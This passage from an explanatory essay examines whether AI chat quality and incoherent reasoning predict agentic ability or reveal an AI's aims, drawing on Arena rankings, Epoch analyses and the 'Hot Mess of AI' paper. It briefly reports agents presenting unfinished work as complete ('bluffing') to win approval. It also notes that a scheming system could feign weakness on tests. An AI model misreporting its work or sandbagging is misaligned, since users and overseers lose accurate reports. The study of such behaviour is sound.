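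OpenAI's o3 is harder to classify. Its reasoning includes strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about reasoning text, disagree about what they mean. One commenter, who worked on the research into o3's reasoning, says the repeated words came almost entirely from safety training, which came after the training that made o3 good at solving problems. Before safety training, its reasoning looked more like private shorthand, similar to phone notes that only the writer can read. Another commenter thinks the odd words are a flaw, and that better training would have made o3 both clearer and more capable. A third compares models from different companies and finds that the strangeness of a model's reasoning has little to do with its ability.

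If the first commenter is right, the repetitions are weak evidence of how well o3 solves problems, because they came from a separate stage of training. The shorthand may still have been useful. These are informed opinions about a model whose full reasoning few outsiders can see. They don't settle whether o3 would have done better in plain English.

Even fluent reasoning gives limited insight into how a model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer, then tested whether the important steps could be picked out from the text alone. Picking them out worked reasonably well when the answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. A reader who finds one step absurd therefore can't easily tell whether the correct answer depended on it.

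### Reasoning in several languages

To someone who reads only English, a sudden run of Chinese characters looks like a malfunction. A bilingual reader may see an ordinary sentence.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced much of this mixing to training that rewards correct results. An early version of QwQ switched languages in 77% of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese, about seven times per problem on average. A related model without that training switched in 9% of its answers. QwQ almost never switched when the problems were in English.

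Many of the switches between languages made sense. In one Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model used the English word "undefined". The Chinese alternatives can also mean "meaningless" or "not yet defined", and each takes two tokens instead of one. In other sentences it used English names for mathematical methods, as a Chinese-speaking student with an English textbook might.

To find out whether switching helped, Li and colleagues blocked English words so that the model had to reason entirely in Chinese. Its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but it did better on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination. The researchers suggest that the model had seen such problems mostly in Chinese and solved them less well when it switched to English. Blocking words may also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to language,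 so the 5.6-point drop can't be attributed entirely to the loss of switching. In a second experiment, a small program predicted which switches would be useful and steered the model accordingly. This raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which supports the idea that some switches help.

A model that is much better in one language than in another can gain a lot by switching. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model derived from R1 on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The model solved 95% of the two-character puzzles in English, 59% in Japanese and 45% in Arabic. Switching from Arabic to English would make sense for such a model, even if it baffled the person who asked the question.

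In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected mixed-language reasoning from 17 models, with questions in 23 languages. They had another model rate its fluency (whether the mixture read naturally) and its accuracy (whether the words had the right meaning in context). After adjusting for the model, the language and the difficulty of the question, they found that accurate mixing was associated with correct answers, while fluency made no significant difference. Reasoning about questions in Burmese, for instance, was often fluent but used the wrong words.

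The fluency ratings were fairly noisy and correlated at only 0.45 with human ratings on a separate set of texts, so a small effect of fluency could have gone unnoticed. Still, an observer who wants to know whether mixed-language reasoning is sound should probably translate the foreign words and check whether they fit, and worry less about how the passage reads.

Erratic switching was a bad sign. Lin and Jurgens measured it with

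burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average length of the stretches in a single language and σ is their standard deviation. A text that changes language every ten words has a burstiness of −1. One with three stretches of a single word and a fourth of 97 words has a burstiness of about 0.25. Higher burstiness went with worse results, which suggests that haphazard switching either harms reasoning or appears when reasoning is already going badly.

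Li and colleagues describe a pattern that fits the second explanation. When QwQ was stuck on a difficult problem or noticed a mistake, it sometimes switched languages completely, and it often still failed to find the answer. Something similar may happen in newer models. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In tests by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, non-Latin characters made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into loops. An engineer who found one such word in the record of a repair would have little reason to worry, but would have good reason to check the work if the words became more frequent among repeated sentences.

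## How well chat quality predicts success on long tasks

Cicero's random messages and R1's garbled reasoning show that a system can talk nonsense and still do well, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers can score many models on both conversation and long tasks and check whether the same models do best on both. Few researchers have measured conversational incoherence itself across many models, so the closest substitute is the preference rating, such as the score Chatbot Arena computes from people's votes.

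### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena, the best-known source of preference ratings, is now called Arena. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. By 22 November 2026, Arena had collected over 9 million votes on 427 models for its text ranking (Arena, 2026).

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each model one number, R, and assumes that the chance of model A winning a vote against model B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

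P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A computer then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Only the differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself. Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes between them. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

These differences are small near the top of the ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first in November with 1,527 points, and a version of Meta's Muse Spark was fifteenth with 1,493. By the formula, the first would beat the fifteenth in only 55% of votes.

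A vote doesn't record why the voter preferred an answer. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured some of the likely reasons. Ten leading AI models worked as agents for six days, each turning the same raw language model from NVIDIA into a usable assistant. The agents chose their own training data and wrote their own code. People at a conference and online then compared the ten assistants, and one that NVIDIA had trained from the same raw model, in an arena like the one above.

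The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length, and 81% when one was more than about seven times as long as the other. Voters also favoured lists and bold text. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete. To separate style from substance, Huang and colleagues used a correction that Arena also applies, which adds the differences in length and formatting to the formula as extra terms. This shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten assistants from 365 points to 208. The best would beat the worst 89% of the time before the correction, and 77% of the time if their answers had the same length and formatting.

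Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two other influences on votes, both of which Arena now corrects for. In one type of comparison, voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Companies can also tune a model to win votes. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released version of Llama 4 was not tuned this way and therefore ranked lower.

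A preference rating therefore combines coherence with length, layout, accuracy and anything else voters like. It may also be a poor measure of whether a model can keep track of a long conversation. Only 86 of the 1,291 comparisons that Huang and colleagues accepted included a follow-up question, and a model that answers once has no earlier reply to contradict. The help-desk model, which went wrong over several replies, could have earned a good rating from voters who asked it one question each.

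### Evidence that abilities rise together

To compare two rankings of the same models, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five models, listed from best to worst at chat, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth at long tasks. Four models are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. ρ does not depend on how far apart the scores are, which is useful when many models score close to the maximum.

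Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computed this correlation for every pair among about 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models' rankings on a mathematics test therefore predict their rankings in coding nearly as well as their rankings on another mathematics test.

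That is consistent with a general ability that also helps a model converse. However, Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figures are only indirect evidence about conversation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such a general ability more directly. This method adds up each model's benchmark scores, weighted so that the total accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

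The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores highly on it is good at most things. Graduate-level science questions, for example, had a weight of 0.30, and fixing bugs in real software had a weight of 0.23.

The result is less certain because few models have taken every test. Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which could make the scores look more orderly than they are. Even so, half the variation is a lot for one number to capture across tests this different.

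Epoch considers two explanations for why models' abilities rise together. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once.

The difference matters to the help-desk customer. If one general ability determines performance on every task, a model that converses badly is probably weaker all round. If the abilities are separate, the company may only have put less work into conversation. Both explanations predict high correlations, so she can't tell from the correlations alone which is right.

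### Evidence that agentic tasks differ

Epoch's second component is some evidence for separate abilities. It had large positive weights for agentic tasks, including simulated office work (0.42), operating a computer (0.35) and building factories in the video game Factorio (0.33). Its weights were negative for understanding videos (−0.35) and for very hard mathematics (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

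The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch does not consider it strong evidence. But it fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding, which would make its models unusually good at agentic tasks for their general level, but not at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found the same pattern across most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics had almost disappeared in two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose mathematics scores were within a point of their general scores, so an uneven capability profile can change from one version to the next.

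Ordinary tests can also predict agentic performance poorly. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared raw models' scores on common tests with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix faults in real software. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, but their SWE-bench scores spanned 30 points. Scores on standard tests of coding and school mathematics were also only weakly correlated with SWE-bench scores.

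Qin and colleagues then wrote new questions from the records of successful agents. A question might show the first steps of a repair and ask for the next one. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench scores. They also differed between models of similar size and design. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8% on the software questions, while SmolLM3-3B averaged 24.3%. Qin and colleagues think this gap is mainly due to whether the training data included material suited to agents.

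Tests that use pictures show a similar pattern. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations that agents face, such as where to click on a screen or how a robot should move. Models' ranks on these questions were compared with their ranks on three ordinary tests, and the correlation was 0.67 for college-level questions with images, 0.59 for graduate-level science and 0.44 for reading charts.

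By contrast, scores on their spatial planning questions had a correlation of 0.895 with scores on SpatialWorld, a test in which models act in simulated surroundings. Only 12 models were included, and this was the closest match among the five kinds of question. Still, as with the software questions, a test predicted agentic performance best when it resembled the agent's work.

On questions about websites, 78% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro mistakes that Gupta and colleagues analysed came from failing to locate the right part of the screen. Misunderstanding the task was rare. A person chatting with the model would see that it understood requests well, but would have no way of noticing that it had trouble locating parts of a screen.

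### Chat votes compared with test scores

None of these correlations involves people's opinions of a conversation. Huang and colleagues' study does, because they ran their ten assistants through 20 benchmarks as well as the vote. They expressed a model's result on each benchmark as a share of the distance between the raw model and NVIDIA's own assistant:

progress = 100 × (model − raw model) / (NVIDIA's assistant − raw model)

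They measured a model's overall progress by its median over 12 benchmarks, which had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the preference ratings. The table shows how closely some individual benchmarks matched the ratings.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Correlation with preference ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Answers chat questions, with an AI as judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Answers hard chat questions, with an AI as judge | 0.85 |
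| SciCode | Writes code for scientific problems | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Solves competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | Solves competition mathematics | −0.30 |

In WildBench, a language model rates answers to chat questions, which is nearly the same measurement as the human vote. The 0.95 therefore mainly shows that the model's ratings and the human votes favored the same assistants.

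The two mathematics results are uncertain for a different reason. With only ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so the true relationship might be moderately positive or moderately negative.

The agent Muse Spark 1.3 trained its assistant on long passages of reasoning. The assistant scored 67% on AIME, the best of the ten assistants, but voters ranked it eighth. The arena hid its reasoning and limited its length, and in about 9% of its answers the reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the arena had to ask for a final answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the long reasoning that made the assistant good at mathematics also made people like it less.

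Presentation affected the benchmarks too. GPQA Diamond requires each answer to end with a line in a set format, and another assistant left this line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers. It scored 2.3%, although guessing among four options should get about 25%. Muse Spark's assistant also omitted the line often and scored 10.3%. Both were near the bottom of the human ratings. Part of the 0.77 for this test may therefore reflect whether an assistant finished its answers properly rather than how much science it knew, since failing to do so lowered both its test score and its human ratings.

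In the second stage of the study, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's in the corrected ratings. The assistant that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gained the most, going from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

Across the ten assistants, the median benchmark gain was only 2% of the distance to NVIDIA's assistant. Changes in benchmark scores were also unrelated to changes in ratings (a correlation of −0.19, well within chance). So although good ratings and good scores tended to go together at first, training could raise the ratings without raising the scores. This is consistent with the two having risen together partly because the agents worked on both.

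None of the 20 benchmarks is a long task for an agent. The Diplomacy games come closer, and Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between 12 models' Arena ratings and their results in those games. The models could send messages while they played, so some of that correlation may exist because good conversation directly improved their results.

### Why the correlations differ

The range of models compared explains much of the disagreement. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks, from the evaluation organisation METR, measures how long a task an agent can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). GPT-2 XL struggled to keep a paragraph on one subject and was also very poor at long tasks. Including it raises the correlation between almost any two abilities. Another benchmark,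 Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, which are similar enough for two tests to rank them differently.

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. If r is the correlation over all models and u is the spread of the narrower group as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation within the narrower group is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose that chat quality and success on long tasks have a correlation of 0.9 over every model since 2019, and that an observer wants to choose among this year's best models, whose chat quality varies only 30% as much. Then r is 0.9, u is 0.3, and

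r′ = 0.27 / √(0.19 + 0.073) ≈ 0.53

The correlation between chat quality and success is weaker among the best models because they differ little in chat quality, and these small differences account for only small differences in success. Everything else that affects success, such as practice with tools, varies as much among the best models as it does across all models. Chat quality accounts for 81% of the variation in success across all models, but only 28% among the best.

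The result is approximate because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout and strictly applies only to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. A weaker correlation shrinks even more. Epoch's correlation of 0.68 between categories would fall to about 0.27 if it behaved the same way.

The MMLU results are probably an extreme case. The six models scored within two points of one another, so their MMLU scores could hardly have predicted a 30-point difference in anything. This makes MMLU a poor way to choose among them, but it might still separate them from much weaker models.

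Small samples also lower the correlation. Gupta and colleagues ran the ordinary tests on samples of only 150 to 250 questions, and a model that would get 80% of all such questions right can easily score 77% or 83% on a sample of 150 by chance. The correlation also depends on how similar the tasks are. The questions that correlated at 0.44 with chart reading included a set that correlated at 0.895 with a similar interactive test.

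Huang and colleagues' models had a correlation of 0.73 even though they all came from one raw model, because they still varied widely in basic skills. The agents had to teach their assistants everything from following instructions to ending an answer, and some did this much better than others. An assistant that has not learned to finish its answers does badly both with voters and on tests.

Chat quality predicts success on long tasks well when the models differ greatly, as a 2023 model does from one of today's best. It is a much poorer guide for choosing between two current models from leading companies, which is the choice most customers face.

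### Arena's rankings of chat and agents

Arena now ranks agents too, so the same models appear in both kinds of ranking. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 69 models and about a million sessions in which people gave agents real programming work. Arena assigns models to sessions at random and scores what happens in each one, rather than asking users to choose between two answers.

When Arena's agent rankings began in June 2026, a task counted as a success if the user's last click on it was an approval. A separate score compared praise, such as "looks great", with complaints, such as "this is broken". Other scores measured how well an agent responded to corrections and recovered from its own faulty commands. Arena has since revised some of these definitions, but it still scores task completion and praise separately.

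The table compares the positions of seven models on 22 November 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much computation the model may use.

| Model | Text ranking | Coding Index | Task completion in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st | 7th | 6th |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2nd | below 15th | 15th |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th | 5th | 8th |
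| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8th | 1st | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9th | 10th | 11th |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | below 15th | 8th | 5th |

Six of the seven are in the top 15 for both text and task completion, and the rank correlation between their positions on the two lists is −0.09. This number is only weak evidence, because six models are very few and picking only those near the top of both lists tends to lower the correlation. The chat ratings of these six also span just 25 points, so the top one would beat the bottom one in only 54% of votes. Still, someone who chose a coding agent by its place in the text ranking would have picked Gemini 4 Carbon over Claude Fable 5.2 and ruled out GPT-6 Astra early.

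The subject of the questions doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Gemini 4 Carbon is still first when Arena counts only chat votes on software questions. The models people prefer for software questions are apparently not quite the ones that do the best software work.

The computation settings may explain some of it. Claude Fable 5.2 typically worked for about an hour on a coding task and cost $33, while Gemini 4 Carbon took 17 minutes and cost about $2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,380 points on the Coding Index at its highest setting and 1,315 at the next one down. That 65-point gap is larger than many of the gaps between different models.

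The agent rankings don't measure ability alone either. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Coding Index by 107 points, but on task completion it was 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its lead must come mainly from the index's other scores, which include how much users praised it. The task completion score may also depend on what the agent tells the user. Arena reports that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believed such a message could well click to approve.

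Huang and colleagues' study is a small further check because the ten agents that trained the assistants were carrying out a six-day task. In Arena's text ranking, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 are tied on 1,498 points, MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1,481, and GPT-6 Astra is outside the top 15. Their results on the task were in almost the opposite order. In the corrected ratings, GPT-6 Astra's assistant came first of the ten, MiMo's came third, and Gemini's and Muse Spark's came seventh and eighth. GPT-6 Astra's assistant also made the most progress on the benchmarks, at 76%, compared with 41% to 45% for the other three.

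Each agent did the task only once, and four agents are too few to establish a pattern. But Gemini stopped after 12 hours, with 981 of its 1,000 hours of computing time unused, because its assistant had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test that Gemini had written. Knowing when a job is finished is part of strategic competence, and people who vote on single answers can't see whether a model has this skill.

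## What incoherence shows about an AI's intentions

Rankings of chat and coding measure models' abilities, not their intentions. The help-desk customer also concluded that the model means no harm.

Philosophers disagree about whether a program can intend anything, but a modest definition is enough for judging risk. A system has a steady aim if its actions keep tending towards the same result in different attempts and circumstances, whether or not it wants anything as a person does. The customer may mean that the model has no steady aim, that its aim is harmless, or that it cannot do harm. People easily confuse these claims, but none of them follows from another.

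### Aimless, harmless and powerless systems

A system with no steady aim can still do harm. If the customer believes the reply that her files are safe, cancels her plan and loses them, she has been harmed even though the system wasn't trying to harm her. Short-lived aims can be dangerous too. An agent that spends an hour trying to get people's passwords may have them by the time it drifts on to something else.

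A harmless aim doesn't prevent harm either. An agent that only wants to free disk space may pursue that aim very steadily and delete the company's only backup.

Whether a system can do harm depends largely on its skill and access. A chess program with no network connection aims steadily at checkmate and can't hurt anyone. A program written to steal passwords can't hurt anyone from a disconnected computer either, but its aim is harmful, and it becomes dangerous as soon as someone connects the computer to a network.

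Incoherent conversation can suggest that a system is too weak to do harm, but only to the extent that poor conversation goes with poor planning, and only for harm that requires planning. It is hardly evidence at all that the system's aims are harmless. Details that arrive in pieces confuse a model whatever its aims. If models with harmful and harmless aims would mix up the monthly and yearly plans equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the mix-up should not change the customer's opinion of the model's aims.

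An incoherent speaker more plausibly lacks a steady aim, since people who keep contradicting themselves often haven't decided what they want. Whether the same is true of AI systems depends on how consistently they act, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How people guess at an AI's aims

If the customer can learn so little about the model's aims from the chat, her belief that it means no harm probably comes partly from elsewhere. One likely source is her idea of what she would want in its place.

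*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) found that people expect an AI's choices to resemble human choices in general and their own in particular. This is related to human projection, but concerns preferences rather than difficulty. Participants first made decisions, with money at stake, about taking risks, waiting for money, sharing with others and playing strategic games. Then they predicted what an AI chatbot would choose in the same situations when told to act for a human user. They earned a bonus if a prediction came close to GPT-4o's average choice.

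In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice, so that someone who took more risks tended to expect the AI to take more as well. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

expected AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (actual AI choice − average human choice)

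Here ρ is how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r is how much of the AI's real difference from people they notice. Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the average person would put $50 out of $100 into a risky investment, one participant would put in $80, and the AI puts in $20. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.2, the participant expects the AI to invest (0.5 × $80) + (0.5 × $50) − (0.2 × $30) = $59. Someone who projected nothing and noticed the whole difference would have a ρ of 0 and an r of 1, and would expect $20.

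People projected their own preferences onto the AI about as strongly as they did onto other people in a second version of the experiment. But they predicted other people's choices much more accurately, presumably because other people really are more like them. Experience with AI had no clear effect on projection or accuracy.

This sort of mistake can make a better AI do more damage. In He and colleagues' model, a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the ideal one. Suppose a user with average preferences would lose 4 by deciding alone. The AI's choices are 5 away from the ideal, a loss of 25, but with an r of 0.4 the user thinks they are only 2 away, a loss of 4, and so is indifferent between deciding alone and delegating to the AI. If the company improves the AI slightly, to 4.9 away, the loss the user expects from delegating falls below 4. The user then delegates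 and actually loses about 24.

Most people probably regard their own aims as decent. A customer who projects hers onto the model will first assume that it means well, and its blunders will then remove any remaining worry that it is cleverer than it looks. This is a guess about how the two reactions combine, because He and colleagues studied choices about money, not harm or incoherent talk. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may choose more as people expect. He and colleagues think the tendency to project one's own preferences will last longer, since people who want different things cannot all be right about what the same AI will choose.

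Whether people look for a motive behind an AI's mistake also depends on the setting. A help desk customer has little reason to look for one, unlike a player in a game of Diplomacy, where researchers have accused Cicero of lying.

### Steady errors and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong result or by behaving erratically. They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

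error = bias² + variance

To use it, researchers give a model the same task many times. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is the error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each try four times. Error here is the average squared distance from 10.

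| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |

When the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 and one that alternates between 6 and 14 are equally wrong. If the number were a dose of medicine, the first model would overdose every patient, while the second would overdose half and underdose the rest. Averaging several answers would correct the second model's error but not the first's.

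Error-incoherence measures inconsistency in a model's results, not how muddled the model sounds. A model could explain each of its alternating answers in flawless prose, or write nonsense and still answer 14 every time. A model that tells a customer two different things about her files shows some inconsistency and some muddled talk. But a model that misreads every question in the same way would have low error-incoherence and still be exasperating to talk to.

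Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, and repairs to real software. For each repair, they recorded which of the project's tests it passed and measured how far it was from passing them all. They also tested for risky attitudes, with questions such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one of these differently almost every time. When these questions were open-ended, there was no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the responses varied.

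Errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because models think longer about harder questions. To allow for that, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were still clearly more erratic, although they were about as successful on average.

Long reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence instead of its cause, since a model that has gone off track may write more as a result. When the researchers deliberately gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That would be unexpected if long reasoning by itself made models erratic.

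Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also less erratic. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, but this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes on a task like walking to the bottom of a valley. Each network learned to predict the next step of a program that always moves downhill, then had to continue from its own predictions. Larger networks ended nearer the bottom, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there reliably.

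Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent by the first group tended to rank lower for coherence with the second. The rankings are only opinions, and they concern whether behaviour serves a single goal, not whether talk makes sense. But people can evidently think of something as both clever and erratic, which the help-desk customer did not do.

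### Erratic behaviour and long plans

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI systems are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. There is a good argument for this when the goal takes many steps. Suppose a harmful scheme needs 40 actions, and a system has a 10% chance of straying from the scheme at each one. It will finish about 1.5% of the time (0.9^40). If the chance of straying is 1%, it will finish 67% of the time. Erratic behaviour is therefore a sound reason to doubt that a system can carry out any long plan, good or bad.

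The same arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion about a system that does long jobs well. The help-desk model can evidently keep pursuing an aim for as long as a large repair takes, regardless of what it told the customer about her refund.

A system can also take erratic steps without producing an erratic result if it can check and correct its work along the way. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. An agent usually can't average its actions, because it can't repeatedly undo a sent email or a file deletion and compare the results. But it can run tests, notice a mistake and return to an earlier version of a program.

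### Objections to the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, objects that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. Neither score seems to be a reason for reassurance or worry about a system's goals.

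The difficulty is greater with failures that either happen or don't. Suppose an agent does something forbidden in a fraction p of its runs. Give those runs a score of 1 and the others 0, so that the right value is 0. Then

bias² = p²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = p² + p(1 − p) = p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. If its developer halves the rate, the figure rises to 0.95, even though the reason for the misbehaviour may not have changed. The measure for software repairs works the same way for each test the code has to pass, and the total also depends on whether failures are concentrated in the same few tests. This doesn't account for the result for longer runs, which were about as successful as shorter ones. But it is risky to conclude that a good model has less of a goal than a bad one because its errors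 are more incoherent.

A high error-incoherence score can also hide a consistent bias that matters. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases for a company, overpaying a favoured supplier by $1 on average, with independent random errors of about $10 in either direction. Its bias² is 1, its variance is 100, and its error-incoherence is 0.99. Over all the purchases, the random errors mostly cancel out, typically leaving a difference of about $1,000, while the overpayments add up to $10,000. An auditor who looked at only a few purchases would see the random errors but miss the bias.

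Erratic behaviour can serve a consistent aim. A footballer who randomly sends half of their penalties to the left and half to the right is always trying to score, and varies the shots for that reason. A researcher would find the player very inconsistent by recording where the ball went but not by counting goals, so the inconsistency score depends on which result the researcher chooses to record.

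The critique adds that the paper more or less assumes that AI systems don't scheme or deceive. A system that pretended to be incapable could indeed look weak or erratic on tests meant to reveal its aims.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They split bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what people wanted. The second part barely came up in their tasks because the right answer was clear. Where it does come up, they worry that it will make up most of the error as models improve. For example, a help-desk model trained to earn high satisfaction scores might learn to tell customers whatever pleases them. A more capable model would do so more reliably.

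Some of the dispute is about words. Hägele and colleagues wrote in their blog summary that failures on harder tasks are increasingly "dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment", which sounds like a finding about goals. The summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also uses "incoherence", but the later version uses "error-incoherence". The new term is better because it is harder to mistake for a description of a confused mind. The experiments are decent evidence that models of 2025 often failed inconsistently on long, hard tasks, but they are weak evidence about what those models were aiming at and even weaker evidence about what a muddled chat reveals.

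### Stated values and actual choices

Models' descriptions of their values are a poor guide to their choices, so an observer can't rely on asking a model about its aims. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire that measures ten values, such as security, benevolence and power, by asking how far the respondent identifies with people in short portraits. The models also answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each option was something the person seeking advice could do, and each expressed a different value.

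The researchers then compared how highly each model rated the ten values with how often it chose them. The correlation averaged only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 people who did the same, so people also show a gap between the values they rate highly and the ones they choose.

The models' choices were very steady. Any two models had almost the same pattern of choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more. Rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores by about 9% on average and their choices by about 2.5%. Someone who read only the questionnaires would have thought the models less settled than their choices showed.

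The models may have agreed with each other partly because of the questions. People's average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models', so perhaps the sensible options expressed some values more often than others. When a question came up again with its options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time, yet few observers would conclude that those people had no aims.

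Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably close the gap. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models which of the same ten values they would encourage or discourage when advising someone about a particular dilemma. The models then gave the advice, once straight away and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice promoted. The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values on 500 dilemmas, where 1 is a perfect match.

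| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The match got worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation that were missing from its advice, while security and concern for others were more likely to carry over. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that companies' training favours socially acceptable answers. They also found that correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning.

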